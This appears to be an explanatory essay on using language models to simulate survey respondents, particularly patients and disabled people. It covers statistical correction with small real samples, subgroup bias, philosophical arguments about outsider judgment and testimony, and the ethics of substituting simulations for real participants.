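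These models did not generally exaggerate group differences. Changing a persona from an ordinary employee to a manager moved its answers by 0.49 standard deviations, close to the real difference of 0.46. But the simulated data contained relationships that the real data did not. The models produced a statistically significant indirect effect of one factor on another in four of the seven cases where there was no detectable effect among the employees. In a health study, this kind of error could suggest that a program improves patients' lives by raising their confidence when it does not.

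### Correcting an average with real answers

Rectification leaves the simulated answers as they are and corrects only the estimate based on them:

corrected average = simulated average + average gap between real and simulated answers in a small real sample

In an invented example, a health service wants to know how patients with some condition value their own health, on the scale where 1 is full health. It has the profiles of 1,050 patients. A model simulates 1,000 of them, and the simulated answers average 0.45. The service asks the other 50, whose answers average 0.62. The model's simulations of those same 50 average 0.46, which is too low by 0.62 − 0.46 = 0.16, so the corrected average is 0.45 + 0.16 = 0.61.

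The 50 patients alone would have given 0.62. Rearranging the sum shows how little the model contributes:

0.62 + (0.45 − 0.46) = 0.61

The result comes mainly from the real patients' answers. The simulations shift it by only 0.01, because the model predicts that the 50 value their health slightly more than the other 1,000 do. If the model rated every patient 0.3 lower, both simulated averages would fall by 0.3 and the result would still be 0.61, so the method can use a badly biased model.

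*Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) set out the general method, which also works for medians and regressions and gives valid margins of error. These are guaranteed only if the real sample is a random draw from the same population as the simulated one and the model did not train on the answers used to correct it. If the 50 patients were the ones well enough to answer a survey, the corrected average would have the same bias as their own average, except for any part the model could detect from their profiles.

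### When the correction saves effort

Since the real patients would give an unbiased answer by themselves, the only reason to add simulations is to make the estimate more precise. For this, it helps to give the simulations a weight, w:

corrected average = real average + w × (simulated average of the 1,000 − simulated average of the 50)

A weight of 0 ignores the model, and a weight of 1 gives the simple correction above. With the best weight and a very large number of simulations, the variance of the estimate is

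(variance of real answers ÷ number of real people) × (1 − ρ²)

Here ρ is the correlation between people's real answers and the simulated answers of those same people. Its square is the share of the variation in real answers that the model explains, and real people still have to supply the rest. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) uses this to give a rule for planning studies, in which the number of real people needed falls by a fraction of about ρ².

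| Correlation with real individuals | Saving | Real people needed instead of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.1% | 999 |
| 0.2 | 4% | 960 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 750 |
| 0.7 | 49% | 510 |
| 0.9 | 81% | 190 |

In the invented case, a correlation of 0.2 would let the service question about 48 patients instead of 50. Simulating a million patients instead of 1,000 would barely change this.

A poorly chosen weight can make the estimate less precise. If the simulated answers vary as much as the real ones and the correlation is 0.2, a weight of 1 increases the variance by about 60%, so the service would do better to discard the simulations than to use that weight. The best weight would be about 0.2, which gives a corrected average of 0.618, very close to the patients' own average.

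Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, tested the method on a question about diet from an American health survey and two questions from Pew Research Center polls. Without correction, the simulated averages were off by 35% to 86%, depending on how the researchers produced them. With 100 real answers and a tuned weight on the simulated ones, the average error fell to between 3% and 5%. Most of this improvement came from the real answers, since the tuned weights averaged only 0.05 to 0.3. Adding the simulated answers improved precision by as much as having 1% to 7% more respondents on average, and 14% at best. With the weight fixed at 1, precision was worse than with the real answers alone.

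Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, found even less benefit from using the Twin-2K-500 twins. Across 12 experiments, the median correlation between the answers of twins and people who had received the same version of a question was 0.028. In one experiment on how wording affects choices, the twins reproduced the average effect fairly well (0.94 standard deviations, compared with 0.76 among people), but the correlation between their answers and people's was 0.003, so they predicted almost nothing about who would react more than others.

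The researchers then considered a study that recruited only 90% of its planned participants and used twins to make up for the missing 10%. The twins would need a correlation of about 0.32, since 0.32² is roughly 0.10. The highest correlation in the 12 experiments was 0.26, and at the studies' actual sizes the twins never made up the shortfall in 500 attempts per experiment. In a more favorable test on partisan attitudes, where the persona included the person's party, GPT-5.4 reached an average correlation of 0.222. The best saving for any of six models was 6.9%, using a weight calculated from the full set of human answers. When Wang, Hunt and colleagues estimated the weight from a small sample, as a real study would have to, the simulations often made the result less precise.

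### Why each small group needs its own sample

Applying the same correction to everyone removes the population's average error, which depends mostly on the majority, but can make the estimates for a minority worse. Suppose that 95% of a hospital's patients are sighted and 5% are blind, and that a model rates the sighted patients' lives 0.05 too high and the blind patients' lives 0.10 too low. The average error is 0.95 × 0.05 − 0.05 × 0.10, or about 0.04 too high. Subtracting 0.04 from every estimate corrects the hospital's average and almost corrects the figure for sighted patients, but the figure for blind patients goes from 0.10 too low to 0.14 too low.

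Something similar happened in the diet survey. Krsteski and colleagues applied the same correction to everyone, and the error fell in six of the seven subgroups they checked, including Black and Mexican American respondents. It fell from 13.9% to 8.7% for men but rose from 4.6% to 7.3% for women. They warn that a correction based on sparse or unrepresentative data can pull estimates toward majority patterns and leave minorities misjudged.

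A method can also have almost no average error and still be wrong about particular groups. In *Can Large Language Models Revolutionize Survey Research?* (2026), a study of how people prepare for disasters, this happened with one method of filling in missing answers. Its errors for respondents with several vulnerabilities and for those with none ran in opposite directions and largely cancelled out, so a planner who saw only the average would not have known that the method was wrong for the people most at risk.

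Researchers can instead estimate how the error varies with people's characteristics and use that estimate to correct each simulated answer. *This human study did not involve human subjects* describes this approach, which gives the right average in large samples if the estimate is accurate. If the real sample includes only two blind people, the estimate can't be accurate for blind people. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (2026) tested the simple correction with human samples that contained too many men, conservatives or highly educated people. The correction's success depended on whether the error measured in the skewed sample also held for the people missing from it, which a researcher can't check without asking some of those people.

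Applying a correction to a different population is riskier still. Wang, Hunt and colleagues measured models' errors in one American sample and applied the corrections to simulations of another. When Llama 4 Scout was given only the person's party, the correction moved the result further from the human figures. The second sample had never answered the questions, so even the successful corrections could be checked only for agreement with the first group, and their accuracy for the second remained untested.

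The formula for comparing two groups shows what this means for the cost of a study. Chen, Guo and Li give each group its own term, with its own number of real people and its own correlation:

variance of the difference ≈ V₁(1 − ρ₁²)/n₁ + V₂(1 − ρ₂²)/n₂

V is the variance of a group's real answers. If a study asks 500 sighted and 20 blind patients, and the variances and correlations are the same in both groups, the blind group contributes 25 times as much uncertainty as the sighted group. Adding simulated blind patients can't remove that uncertainty, however many are added. An equally precise estimate takes about as many real people for a small group as for a large one, so rectification doesn't reduce the number needed any further for the groups that are hardest to recruit. The reduction will be smaller for a small group if the simulations flatten the differences within it more, or reflect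 less information about its members.

### Patients and disabled people

No published study appears to have built simulations from long interviews with patients or disabled people and checked them against those people's later answers. Nor does any appear to have corrected simulated answers about living with a disability using real people's answers. The diet survey was about health, but its participants were members of the general public. In Taiwan, one question was about satisfaction with the healthcare system, and the models averaged 58% on it, compared with 64% for the trained program. The tests by Bean and colleagues and Ma and colleagues didn't involve real patients either.

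Interviews with disabled people could well improve a simulation if they covered the subject of the later questions. Park and colleagues' participants spoke with an AI in English for two hours, which would exclude many deaf people and people who have difficulty speaking, so these interviews would need a different design. The interviews would also go out of date as people adapted to their conditions. Park and colleagues checked their simulations against answers given within a few weeks of the interview, so their results can't show how long a simulation stays accurate.

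Rectification has a narrower use because it corrects only a summary number, such as an average. Krsteski and colleagues point out that the individual responses remain biased. A hospital could use 50 real ratings to correct the average of 1,000 simulated ones, but it could not use the same method to correct 1,000 simulated accounts of what it is like to be a blind patient there.

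## Is a simulated judgment outside imagination?

Where no patients have answered, a simulated patient's judgment rests entirely on what the model learned in training. The model has never been ill, so we might expect it to misjudge illness as healthy people do. Written out in full, the argument has five steps:

1. Outside imagination is a judgment about a condition by someone who has not lived with it.
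2. A language model has not lived with the condition.
3. Its judgment is therefore outside imagination.
4. Outside imagination is a poor guide to life with a condition.
5. The model's judgment therefore deserves no more trust than an outsider's.

### Where the argument is weak

Step 2 is the safest. A language model has no kidneys and has never undergone dialysis. Even someone who suspects that models have experiences of some kind has no reason to think they have experienced dialysis.

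Step 1 works for people but is too broad for anything else. Suppose a spreadsheet holds 500 dialysis patients' ratings of their own lives and calculates the average. The spreadsheet has no experience of illness, but its average is much better evidence than a healthy person's guess. The average is better because patients' answers take the place of the missing experience, whereas the healthy people in the dialysis study relied on their own associations with illness. Step 3 depends on whether a model is more like the spreadsheet or the healthy people, and the first two steps don't settle that.

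The word "imagination" also implies a mental process. *Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants* distinguishes functional equivalence, where a model's outputs resemble people's, from mechanistic equivalence, where the underlying processes do too. A model could give the same values as healthy people without imagining anything. The similarity of the outputs matters more to a health service that needs a number, because a wrong value does the same damage whatever process produced it.

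Step 4 is true of the general public, but some outsiders do better. On simple rating scales, professionals and people close to patients have given values close to the patients' own. Step 5 therefore needs to specify which kind of outsider, since a model might deserve more trust than a stranger but less than a patient's husband.

### What insiders have written

The main objection to the argument is that models are trained on forum posts, memoirs and interviews in which people describe their own illnesses. Most healthy people have read very little of this, and the participants in the dialysis study read a single description. Abdel Haq and colleagues start from a similar idea, that a model trained on a "prodigious corpus of human writing" may reveal what people want from life, but they tested it on the general public, and it may not extend to patients.

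A model can learn from patients' writing and still not draw on it when a prompt mentions a patient. Training text seldom identifies its authors, so a model given a label such as "blind" may draw on writing about blind people instead of writing by them. This should be less of a problem when the subject is the condition itself. A man who writes about his six years on dialysis has to mention dialysis, so his words and the label appear together. Yet Wang and colleagues found that simulated people with impaired vision sounded more like outsiders even when asked what their lives are like. Insiders' accounts were probably in the training text, but they did not dominate the answers.

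People also write for an audience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on disability notes a suspicion that some disabled people overstate how well they are doing because they expect others to discount what they say. They may make some of these statements more to avoid pity than to report how they are doing. Forums for people seeking help may give too negative a picture. Even a perfect summary of everything patients have published could therefore differ from what a representative group of them would tell an interviewer.

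### Outsider, digest or mixture

A simulated patient's judgment has three possible interpretations. The outsider reading is that the model reproduces what people without the condition believe about it. The digest reading is that the model condenses the testimony of people who have the condition. The mixture reading is that it does both, in proportions that may vary by condition.

We can make the mixture precise by giving the insiders a weight, w:

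model's value = w × patients' value + (1 − w) × public's value

Suppose, with invented numbers, that patients value a health state at 0.80, the public values it at 0.55, and the model, answering as a patient, gives 0.60. The insider weight is then

w = (0.60 − 0.55) / (0.80 − 0.55) = 0.2

A pure outsider has a weight of 0 and a pure digest a weight of 1. An answer of 0.90 would give a weight of 1.4, which no mixture of the two groups can produce, so something else must have raised the answer, such as a positive bias acquired in post-training. An answer of 0.40 would give a weight below 0, which would suggest a tendency to exaggerate misfortune.

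An answer within the range may also contain such a bias. If we add a constant b for any general tendency to answer too high or too low, many combinations of w and b give 0.60. The table shows three of them and what the same models would give for two other states.

| | Patients 0.80, public 0.55 | Patients 0.50, public 0.50 | Patients 0.40, public 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight 0.2, no bias | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
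| Weight 0, bias +0.05 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Weight 0.6, bias −0.10 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.34 |

The first state alone can't distinguish a model that draws mostly on outsiders' views with a slight positive bias from one that draws mostly on insiders' testimony with a negative bias. The second state can, because patients and the public agree on it, so any difference between the model and people has to be bias. The third state also helps, because insiders' testimony should lower the model's value while a positive bias should raise it. Some mental health states may be of this third kind.

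With several health states, a researcher can plot the model's value minus the public's against the patients' value minus the public's. The slope of the line is w, and its height where patients and the public agree is b. This assumes the bias is the same for every state. If the bias raised the model's values for mild illness and lowered them for severe illness, the formula would need to be more complicated.

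The weight describes the model's answers and does not measure the share of the training text that patients wrote. A model could get a weight of 1 without drawing on any patient's testimony if its training text included research papers that reported the patients' values.

### Which errors a model could share

People without a condition may misjudge it because they think only about what they would lose. A model has no attention to narrow in this way, but a persona prompt can have a similar effect by making text about the condition more likely. Open-ended answers provide direct evidence of this, such as a simulated blind person bringing up eyesight when asked about immigration. For numerical values, the only evidence is that a sentence about good health had a large effect on GPT-5.4's choices, and the human estimate was too uncertain for a useful comparison. A narrow focus probably isn't the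 main reason healthy people misjudge dialysis, so a model with the same focus would not necessarily make the same error in valuing it.

The idea that people overlook adaptation is better supported as an explanation of their errors, but it is conjecture that models do the same. Models have exaggerated the effect of poor health on life satisfaction, but they have also exaggerated the effect of unemployment, so overlooking adaptation may not be the cause. A researcher could test this by changing only the time since diagnosis, from two weeks to ten years, and checking whether the model's values rise as patients' do. The colostomy findings suggest a harder test, because a model that just associates "permanent" with "worse" would wrongly rate the permanent group as worse off.

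A short description leaves outsiders to fill in the rest, and they might miss things. The University of Virginia's *What Philosophers Get Wrong About Disability* (2015) gives the example of a blind woman who values not being self-conscious about her looks and not being able to judge other people by theirs. The EQ-5D-5L has no item for either, and few sighted people would think of them.

The philosopher Nomy Arpaly blames such failures on poor imaginations that overlook details, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*. Most people, for example, have never considered that a giraffe's coffee would be cold before it reached the stomach. A model might have an advantage here, because somebody has probably written the missing detail down. But nobody has shown that models use such details when they value a health state, and the dialysis study suggests that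 more detail may not be enough.

None of the causes of people's errors exactly matches the positivity that models learn in training. Models wrote cheerful posts as disabled people, which is consistent with this positivity, but questionnaire answers from the same kind of persona indicated low life satisfaction. Whether trained positivity affects health state utilities, and in which models, is still conjecture.

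### Whether testimony is enough to value an experience

The digest reading assumes that people's reports of an experience can show how good or bad it is. The philosopher L. A. Paul challenges this assumption in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting* (2015) for experiences she calls epistemically transformative, which teach a person what something is like in a way nothing else could. An experience is personally transformative if it also changes the person deeply, for example by replacing their core preferences. Paul's main example is having a first child, which is usually both.

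Paul builds on a thought experiment by Frank Jackson. Mary is a neuroscientist who knows every scientific fact about color but has lived her whole life in a black-and-white room. When she first sees something red, she learns what seeing red is like. Paul adds that, before leaving the room, Mary also can't know whether red will delight or frighten her, or how strongly. She therefore has no rational basis for assigning a value to the experience.

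Paul argues that prospective parents are in the same position. They can't calculate whether a child would make their lives better by imagining having one, because they don't know what it would be like. Other parents' accounts don't solve the problem, just as nobody can learn the taste of Vegemite from a description. Being told that it is "delicious" or "disgusting" isn't enough, because the value of tasting it also depends on how intense the pleasure or disgust is. A person might guess the value correctly, but only by luck.

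If Paul is right, her argument casts doubt on the public's health state values even when no model is involved. Blindness is one of the clearest cases, since someone who has always been sighted can't know what it is like to be blind. When such a person says in a time trade-off interview that they would give up three years of life to avoid blindness, they are relying on a kind of imagination that Paul considers impossible. A model that only imitated these answers would do no better.

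Many philosophers think that Paul asks for too much. In *Transformative Experiences and the Equivocation Objection*, Cath argues that knowing what something is like comes in degrees. Tom Dougherty, Sophie Horowitz and Paulina Sliwa similarly argue in *Expecting the Unexpected* that resemblances to familiar experiences often give enough partial knowledge to estimate a new one's value. This is plausible for dialysis, because most people know what it is like to be tired, to have a needle in their arm and to wait for hours, but it is less plausible for the loss of a sense. A model can't make estimates this way because it has no familiar experiences to start from.

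Other replies rely on testimony and do apply to a model. Elizabeth Harman argues in *Transformative experiences and reliance on moral testimony* (2015) that a woman who can't imagine motherhood can still decide rationally by relying on what others tell her about its value. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa also describe a mystery box. Everyone who looks inside has a good experience, but nobody can describe it. It is rational to look, because we can know that an experience is good without knowing what it is like.

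Paul answers that someone who looks in the box for this reason isn't basing the choice on what the experience will be like for them. She accepts that people could decide whether to have children by checking how parents and childless people have fared, but she finds this a strange way to make such a personal choice. Sally, who has always believed that a child would make her happy, would have to remain childless if the statistics showed that childless people fared better. Paul thinks Sally's choice is authentic only if she assigns the value herself.

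This answer has some force for Sally, but much less for a health service. A service that sets a value for life on dialysis is not choosing a life for itself, so it has no personal perspective to ignore. It needs evidence of how people on dialysis have fared. In *What's So Great About Experience?*, Kauppinen argues that the value of an experience lies in its broadly hedonic quality, roughly how pleasant or unpleasant it is, and that people tend to overestimate how much their choices affect this. If he is right, the service can learn much of what it needs to know about the experience from measurements of patients' moods, even if nobody can convey what dialysis is like.

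Testimony can therefore be enough to estimate how people value a condition, even though it can't give anyone the experience. Paul's argument is a serious objection to outside imagination, but not to the digest reading. A simulated patient could give the right value even if it experiences nothing.

Reports are easier to use in the mystery box case because everyone who looks inside reports the same thing. Sarah Moss, also discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, considers what happens when reports differ. Suppose half of all people who give birth call the experience miraculous, but only 10% of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who may decline one can't conclude that she has a 50% chance of finding the experience miraculous. A persona prompt that mentions only blindness has a similar problem. People who were born blind and people who lost their sight last month may value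 their lives differently, so an average over both groups could be wrong for each.

Insiders' testimony is also limited, because a health state utility compares a condition with full health, and someone born blind has never experienced sight. If Paul is right, that person has as little basis for valuing sight as a sighted person has for valuing blindness. Someone who lost their sight as an adult has known both, but the change may have altered what they care about, so it is unclear whether their earlier or later preferences should count. Even a perfect digest of insiders' testimony would leave this uncertainty unresolved.

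### Who gets the benefit of the doubt

Elizabeth Barnes gives a further reason to take disabled people's testimony seriously. In *Disability minority difference* (2009), she observes that many philosophers treat disability as inherently bad, while many disabled people report that they have benefited from it and like being disabled. In *Reply to Guy Kahane and Julian Savulescu* (2016), she argues that people have often dismissed what marginalized groups, such as gay people in the 1950s and transgender people in the 1980s, said about their own lives. These dismissals were often wrong, and they harmed people who were already vulnerable.

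Barnes concludes that we need very good reasons before deciding that the disability rights movement is systematically mistaken about disability. An intuition that disability must be bad isn't a good enough reason, especially given outsiders' poor record. She does not claim that disabled people are infallible or that belonging to a marginalized group gives them special insight.

We shouldn't give a simulated respondent the same benefit of the doubt. Yancey argues that we should trust a speaker we recognize as being in a position to know, unless we have a specific reason not to. A blind woman is ordinarily in the best position to know whether she is satisfied with her life. When a model writes "I am satisfied with my life" as a blind woman, there is no such life, so nobody is in a position to know whether the sentence is true.

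The model's answer can still be evidence, as a barometer reading is. We trust a barometer because its readings have matched the weather in the past. A model needs a similar record of matching real people's answers, and it can only get one where researchers have asked those people. Simulated reports should count for little until someone shows that they are accurate, whereas a disabled person's report counts unless someone gives a good reason to discount it. If patients value a health state at 0.80 and the simulation puts it at 0.60, we should doubt the simulation first.

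This gives the original argument a better basis. Without a record of accuracy, there is no good reason to trust a model more than an outsider, even though its lack of lived experience doesn't prove that it is equally unreliable.

### An experiment that would decide between the readings

To judge how good a model's record is, researchers would need values for the same health states from patients, from the public, and from one model answering first as a patient and then as a member of the public. If patients gave 0.80 and the public gave 0.55, as in the invented example above, the readings would lead to different predictions.

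| | Model as patient | Model as member of the public |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Digest | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Mixture with an insider weight of 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Digest with a positive bias of 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| Outsider with a positive bias of 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The table is based on the assumption that the model represents the public correctly apart from any bias. Having the model also answer as a member of the public helps check for that bias. An answer of 0.90 as a patient is ambiguous by itself. If the model gives 0.65 as a member of the public, the difference between its two answers equals the real gap of 0.25. It then distinguishes the groups correctly but rates both too high. If it gives 0.90 in both roles, the word "patient" has not changed its answer.

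Patients should value both their own health and written descriptions, because Peeters found a much larger gap for patients' own health. The average gap for descriptions was 0.02, so a change of that size in the model's answer would be enough to turn a pure outsider into a pure digest. The public and the model would value a description of each patient's health, and the patients would also value descriptions of other states. Comparing these values would show how much of the gap comes from having the condition and how much from judging one's own life.

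Parts of the design already exist. *Estimating the Health-Related Quality of Life Benefit of Prophylactic Treatment for COVID-19* describes online interviews from November 2022 that aimed to include 50 people with weakened immune systems. Participants first marked where they would place being dead on a scale from 0 to 100, then used the scale to rate their own health and value described health states. Researchers can convert such ratings to the usual scale. If someone places "dead" at 10 and their own health at 73, the result is (73 − 10) / (100 − 10) = 0.7.

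Researchers could use the interviews behind *A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L* for the public's values. A pilot might not need to recruit anyone. *The Average Patient* (2026) took this approach to psychiatric questionnaires, comparing simulated patients with de-identified public data. But a model may have learned published values in training, in which case a match would show only that it can repeat them. The main experiment should use new answers that researchers keep private until the model has finished.

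Researchers should also test a model before and after post-training. If the positive bias appears only afterwards, post-training is its likely source. If the insider weight also falls, the model had learned something from patients' testimony that post-training made harder to elicit.

The experiment would need more people than most studies of patients recruit. Suppose individual values have a standard deviation of 0.3, and 100 patients and 100 members of the public value the state with the gap of 0.25. An estimated insider weight of 0.2 would have a margin of error of about 0.2, so it would be barely distinguishable from a pure outsider's weight of 0. With 400 people in each group, the margin would fall to about 0.1. Researchers would have to repeat the experiment for each condition, because a model's training data might include a great deal of testimony from dialysis patients but very little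 from people with a rare skin disease.

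## Whether an accurate simulation may stand in for people

Suppose researchers ran that experiment, and the model's answers as a patient matched real patients' answers for every condition they tested. A hospital that wanted to replace its reception desk with touchscreens could simulate its blind patients and correctly predict that most of them would object. The hospital would no longer have to ask the patients in order to learn their views, but it might have other reasons to ask them.

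### Learning about people without hearing from them

The philosopher Miranda Fricker's chapter *Testimonial Injustice*, in her 2007 book *Epistemic Injustice*, discusses speakers whom listeners believe too little because of prejudice. One example is the jury in *To Kill a Mockingbird* that rejects the truthful testimony of Tom Robinson, a Black man. Fricker argues that such listeners treat the speaker as a mere source of information instead of an informant. An informant tells us things, whereas we learn from a mere source by examining it, as when we count a felled tree's rings to work out its age.

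The hospital learns about its blind patients much as we learn the age of the tree. Later philosophers added that we can also wrong people by treating members of a group as interchangeable, or by treating someone as able to answer questions but not to ask any. A persona prompt for "a blind patient" could stand for any blind patient, and the simulated patient responds only to what the hospital asks.

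The hospital could reply that it has not disbelieved anyone. An ordinary survey of 1,000 people leaves out millions of others without wronging them, and learning from people without asking them is often harmless. In another of Fricker's examples, a guest arrives shaking a wet umbrella, and we infer that it is raining. The guest has no reason to feel insulted. She would have a complaint only if we never listened to what she said. On this view, the hospital does little wrong by simulating blind patients on one question if it regularly consults them on others, but it does more wrong if simulation becomes its only way of learning about them.

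A group can be excluded without any prejudice. Fricker describes a group whose members, for complicated social reasons, tend not to vote. They are excluded from the democratic process even though nobody in particular keeps them out. If a hundred hospitals each simulate blind patients to save money, blind people may disappear from research although nobody decided to exclude them. Text about a group can disappear in a similar way. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) audits the filters that developers apply to training text and to models' output. It reports that the filters flag too much content about marginalized groups, especially mentions of transgender people. Human evaluators would have kept most of what the filters removed.

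### Speaking for others

In *The Problem of Speaking for Others*, Alcoff (1991) asked whether it is ever valid to speak for people who are unlike oneself or less privileged, and if so, by what criteria. If nobody ever did so, some people would have no one to speak for them.

Salkin's *Speaking for Others* examines people who speak for a group without being elected or formally chosen, such as Martin Luther King Jr. or a neighbor at a city council meeting. They acquire the role when an audience treats them as speaking for the group, even if they never wanted it. Stanford University's *Philosopher Wendy Salkin tackles the ethics of speaking for others* gives the example of the only Black person in a room, whom the others treat as speaking for all Black people. Townsend and Lupin describe cases in which neither the group nor the supposed spokesperson accepts the role, but the audience ignores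 their protests.

A simulated panel can become a spokesperson in the same way when the hospital's managers treat its output as what blind patients have said, even if its developer says that it represents nobody. Heartland Forward's simulated poll on maternal health had that role for a while, when Axios reported its results as the views of American adults.

A simulation that only forecasts people's views does not speak for them, and this limits what it can do, however accurate its forecasts are. Even if someone could predict every vote in an election, citizens would still have to vote, because voting is how they choose a government as well as how the government learns what they want. Similarly, a man who knows for certain that his neighbor would lend him her car still has to ask before he drives it away.

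Blind patients who object to the touchscreens inform the hospital, but they can also demand a reply, accept a compromise, change their minds or complain to a regulator. If the hospital correctly predicts which compromise they would accept, it still hasn't reached an agreement with them. *Justice After Identity* (2026) calls synthetic representation without voice or accountability a form of "technocratic ventriloquism".

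Many studies need only an accurate forecast. A company choosing between two packaging colors, for example, isn't asking for anyone's permission. The difference between predicting people's answers and having the authority to speak for them matters when the answers help decide something those people have a right to influence, such as how a public hospital treats them.

### The power to refuse or change the question

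*The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion* (Agnew, Bergman and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 16 proposals to replace human participants with AI, of which 13 were papers or technical reports and three were commercial products. Reasons mentioned for replacement included speed or scale (14 proposals), cost (eight), more diverse data (eight) and protecting participants from harm (six). Ten proposals were broadly in favor of replacement and one was broadly critical.

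Agnew and colleagues accept that better models may overcome practical problems such as invented facts and outdated opinions. But their main objection would apply even to an accurate model. They argue that participation should give people some power over a project, as well as giving researchers data.

Human participants can withhold an answer, leave, complain, or report an unethical study to the authorities or the press. Suppose 40% of blind patients would abandon a questionnaire because it assumes they all need a carer. A perfect simulation could predict this, but the researcher could ignore the prediction, change the prompt and collect a full set of answers. With real patients, the researcher would have to change the questionnaire or do without the answers of those who left.

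Most surveys give respondents very little power. Someone who ticks boxes for a few dollars can quit but has no say in the study's purpose, so replacing them with a simulation takes little power from them. Agnew and colleagues themselves criticize projects that call such shallow involvement "participation". Their argument against simulation is much stronger for patient panels and design workshops, where people can change the plan.

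Agnew and colleagues also argue that researchers must be able to imagine trading places with participants. When someone rates two website designs on a scale from 1 to 7, the researcher assumes that the number reflects a preference, as it would if she had chosen it herself. Agnew and colleagues imagine an alien that enters the laboratory, nudges the mouse and registers a 2. The researcher can't tell whether the alien prefers one of the designs or has preferences at all. The comparison has less force against a model with a record of matching people's answers, because a researcher could rely on the model as we rely on a barometer.

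Agnew and colleagues allow for a better kind of substitution, in which participants help set the agenda, check whether the simulations convey their concerns, and can object. Some groups may prefer not to do the work of participating, but researchers would have to ask them. An organization of blind patients might agree to let a hospital simulate its members on routine questions as long as the hospital consults them on important ones. The simulation would then have some authority because the patients agreed to it, not because it was accurate.

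### What researchers learn by meeting people

In *'Simulacrum of Stories'*, Kapania, Agnew and colleagues (2024) had 19 qualitative researchers interview simulated participants. Each researcher brought a transcript from one of their own studies, wrote persona prompts, and questioned GPT-4 for 30 to 45 minutes. Many were surprised by how closely the answers matched what people had told them. One had studied care homes and recognized in GPT-4's answers the residents' complaints about having no say over their daily routines.

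The researchers noticed more differences as the conversations went on. The model tended to list concerns instead of telling stories as people had, and it often merged several people's views into one. One researcher, who studied workers' views of management software, found that the simulated worker praised benefits that managers believe in but workers don't necessarily experience. A better model might not make these mistakes.

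Some other differences were in how people respond to an interviewer. One researcher had assumed that ride-sharing apps gave drivers too little information, until some drivers told her they had all they needed. The model tended to accept whatever her questions implied. In another study, occupational therapists first said they tried not to separate people with dementia from other residents, and admitted only on the fourth day that they often had to. A gig worker clearly knew more about a sensitive practice than he wanted to say. A model might have described it, perhaps drawing on what other workers had written online.

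An accurate simulation could in principle reproduce the drivers' disagreement and the therapists' late admission, but it couldn't replace the relationships interviews can start. Some of the researchers stayed in touch with the people they interviewed, and one later worked with union members. Many participants came because they wanted someone to hear their stories. Kapania and colleagues also raise the question of consent from the people whose writing trained the model. A simulated interview could expose tactics that workers discussed on a forum without expecting researchers to study them.

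The 19 researchers interview people as part of their profession, so they are not neutral judges, and most were skeptical before they began. They also knew that a model was answering, so the study can't show how often a simulated interview would mislead someone who didn't know it was simulated. Meeting researchers isn't always good for the people they study. Kapania and colleagues note that many vulnerable communities distrust researchers who took their stories and offered no lasting support. A simulation would spare these communities another such visit, but the researcher would also never have to answer to them.

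### Where simulation has a better case

Most researchers in Kapania and colleagues' study thought simulated participants could at best help test an interview guide when people were hard to recruit. One warned that even this might steer a project toward topics real participants would not have raised. In Scientific American's *Can AI Replace Human Research Participants?*, the robotics researcher Andrew Hundt suggests using simulated data for preliminary tests and setting it aside once the real study begins. Interview practice, the subject of *Inspectable LLM-Simulated Participants for Qualitative Interview Rehearsal* (2026), carries little risk because the answers don't have to count as evidence about anyone.

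*NeuroDivSim* (Beckefeld and Detjen, 2026) describes a tool that helps designers think about people with ADHD or dyslexia without having a model speak as such a person. A language model breaks a task, such as booking a hotel, into steps that the designer can correct. A fixed program then applies explicit assumptions, for example about how easily someone gets distracted, and marks the steps that may cause trouble. In one run, the booking took 399 seconds with settings based on research about ADHD and 373 seconds with general settings. Beckefeld and Detjen stress that these figures follow from the tool's assumptions and do not predict how people with ADHD would behave.

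Research on distressing subjects is harder to judge. One proposal that Agnew and colleagues reviewed would use simulated people to test what to say to someone who is suicidal, because the wrong words could harm a real participant. An accurate simulation would be valuable here, but researchers could confirm its accuracy only with evidence from people who have been suicidal. Matt Hodgkinson of the Committee on Publication Ethics told Scientific American that such uses are "incredibly risky" because wrong answers could influence treatment. Some people want to talk about painful experiences, and a researcher who simulates them to spare their feelings takes that choice away.

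Asking people to take part in too much research can also be unjust. *Measuring Epistemic Unfairness for Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2026) uses the term epistemic exploitation for systematically overburdening marginalized people with the work of informing others. A small community that receives a dozen similar questionnaires a year might be glad if researchers simulated some of the answers. Or it might prefer fewer studies, better pay or the reuse of answers it has already given. Researchers who want to respect its members' time should let them choose.

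### Patients who cannot speak for themselves

The objections to replacing people with simulations are much weaker when a patient is unconscious and has left no instructions. Someone else has to decide whether to operate, so a prediction doesn't take the place of anyone who could have answered. The relative who would otherwise decide is also speaking for the patient, and relatives often guess wrong. If the aim is to choose what the patient would have chosen, predictions from a model that was reliably more accurate than the relative would be evidence that the relative and the doctors should take seriously.

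Even an accurate predictor shouldn't necessarily make the decision. The daughter may have authority because her father appointed her, or because he would have wanted his family to decide even if they sometimes got it wrong. She can also question the doctors, notice that circumstances have changed, and answer for the decision afterwards. Patients could state in advance whether doctors should consult a predictor and how much weight to give it. The predictor's authority would then come from the patient's consent, as a named relative's does.

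Without such a statement, it matters what the prediction is based on. One based on the patient's own words and past choices at least concerns that person, whereas one based on age, sex and diagnosis treats the patient as interchangeable with similar people. The second kind may still be the only evidence available about someone with no family or friends. Doctors can use either kind as evidence, but they remain responsible for the decision.

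This argument doesn't extend to everyone who is hard to interview. A man with dementia may be unable to weigh the risks of an operation but still able to show that he hates being moved to another room. Someone who can't speak may be able to answer with pictures, a communication device or the help of a person who knows them well. When researchers describe such people as unable to answer, they may only mean that the study has no suitable way to ask them.

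### Simulated patient panels

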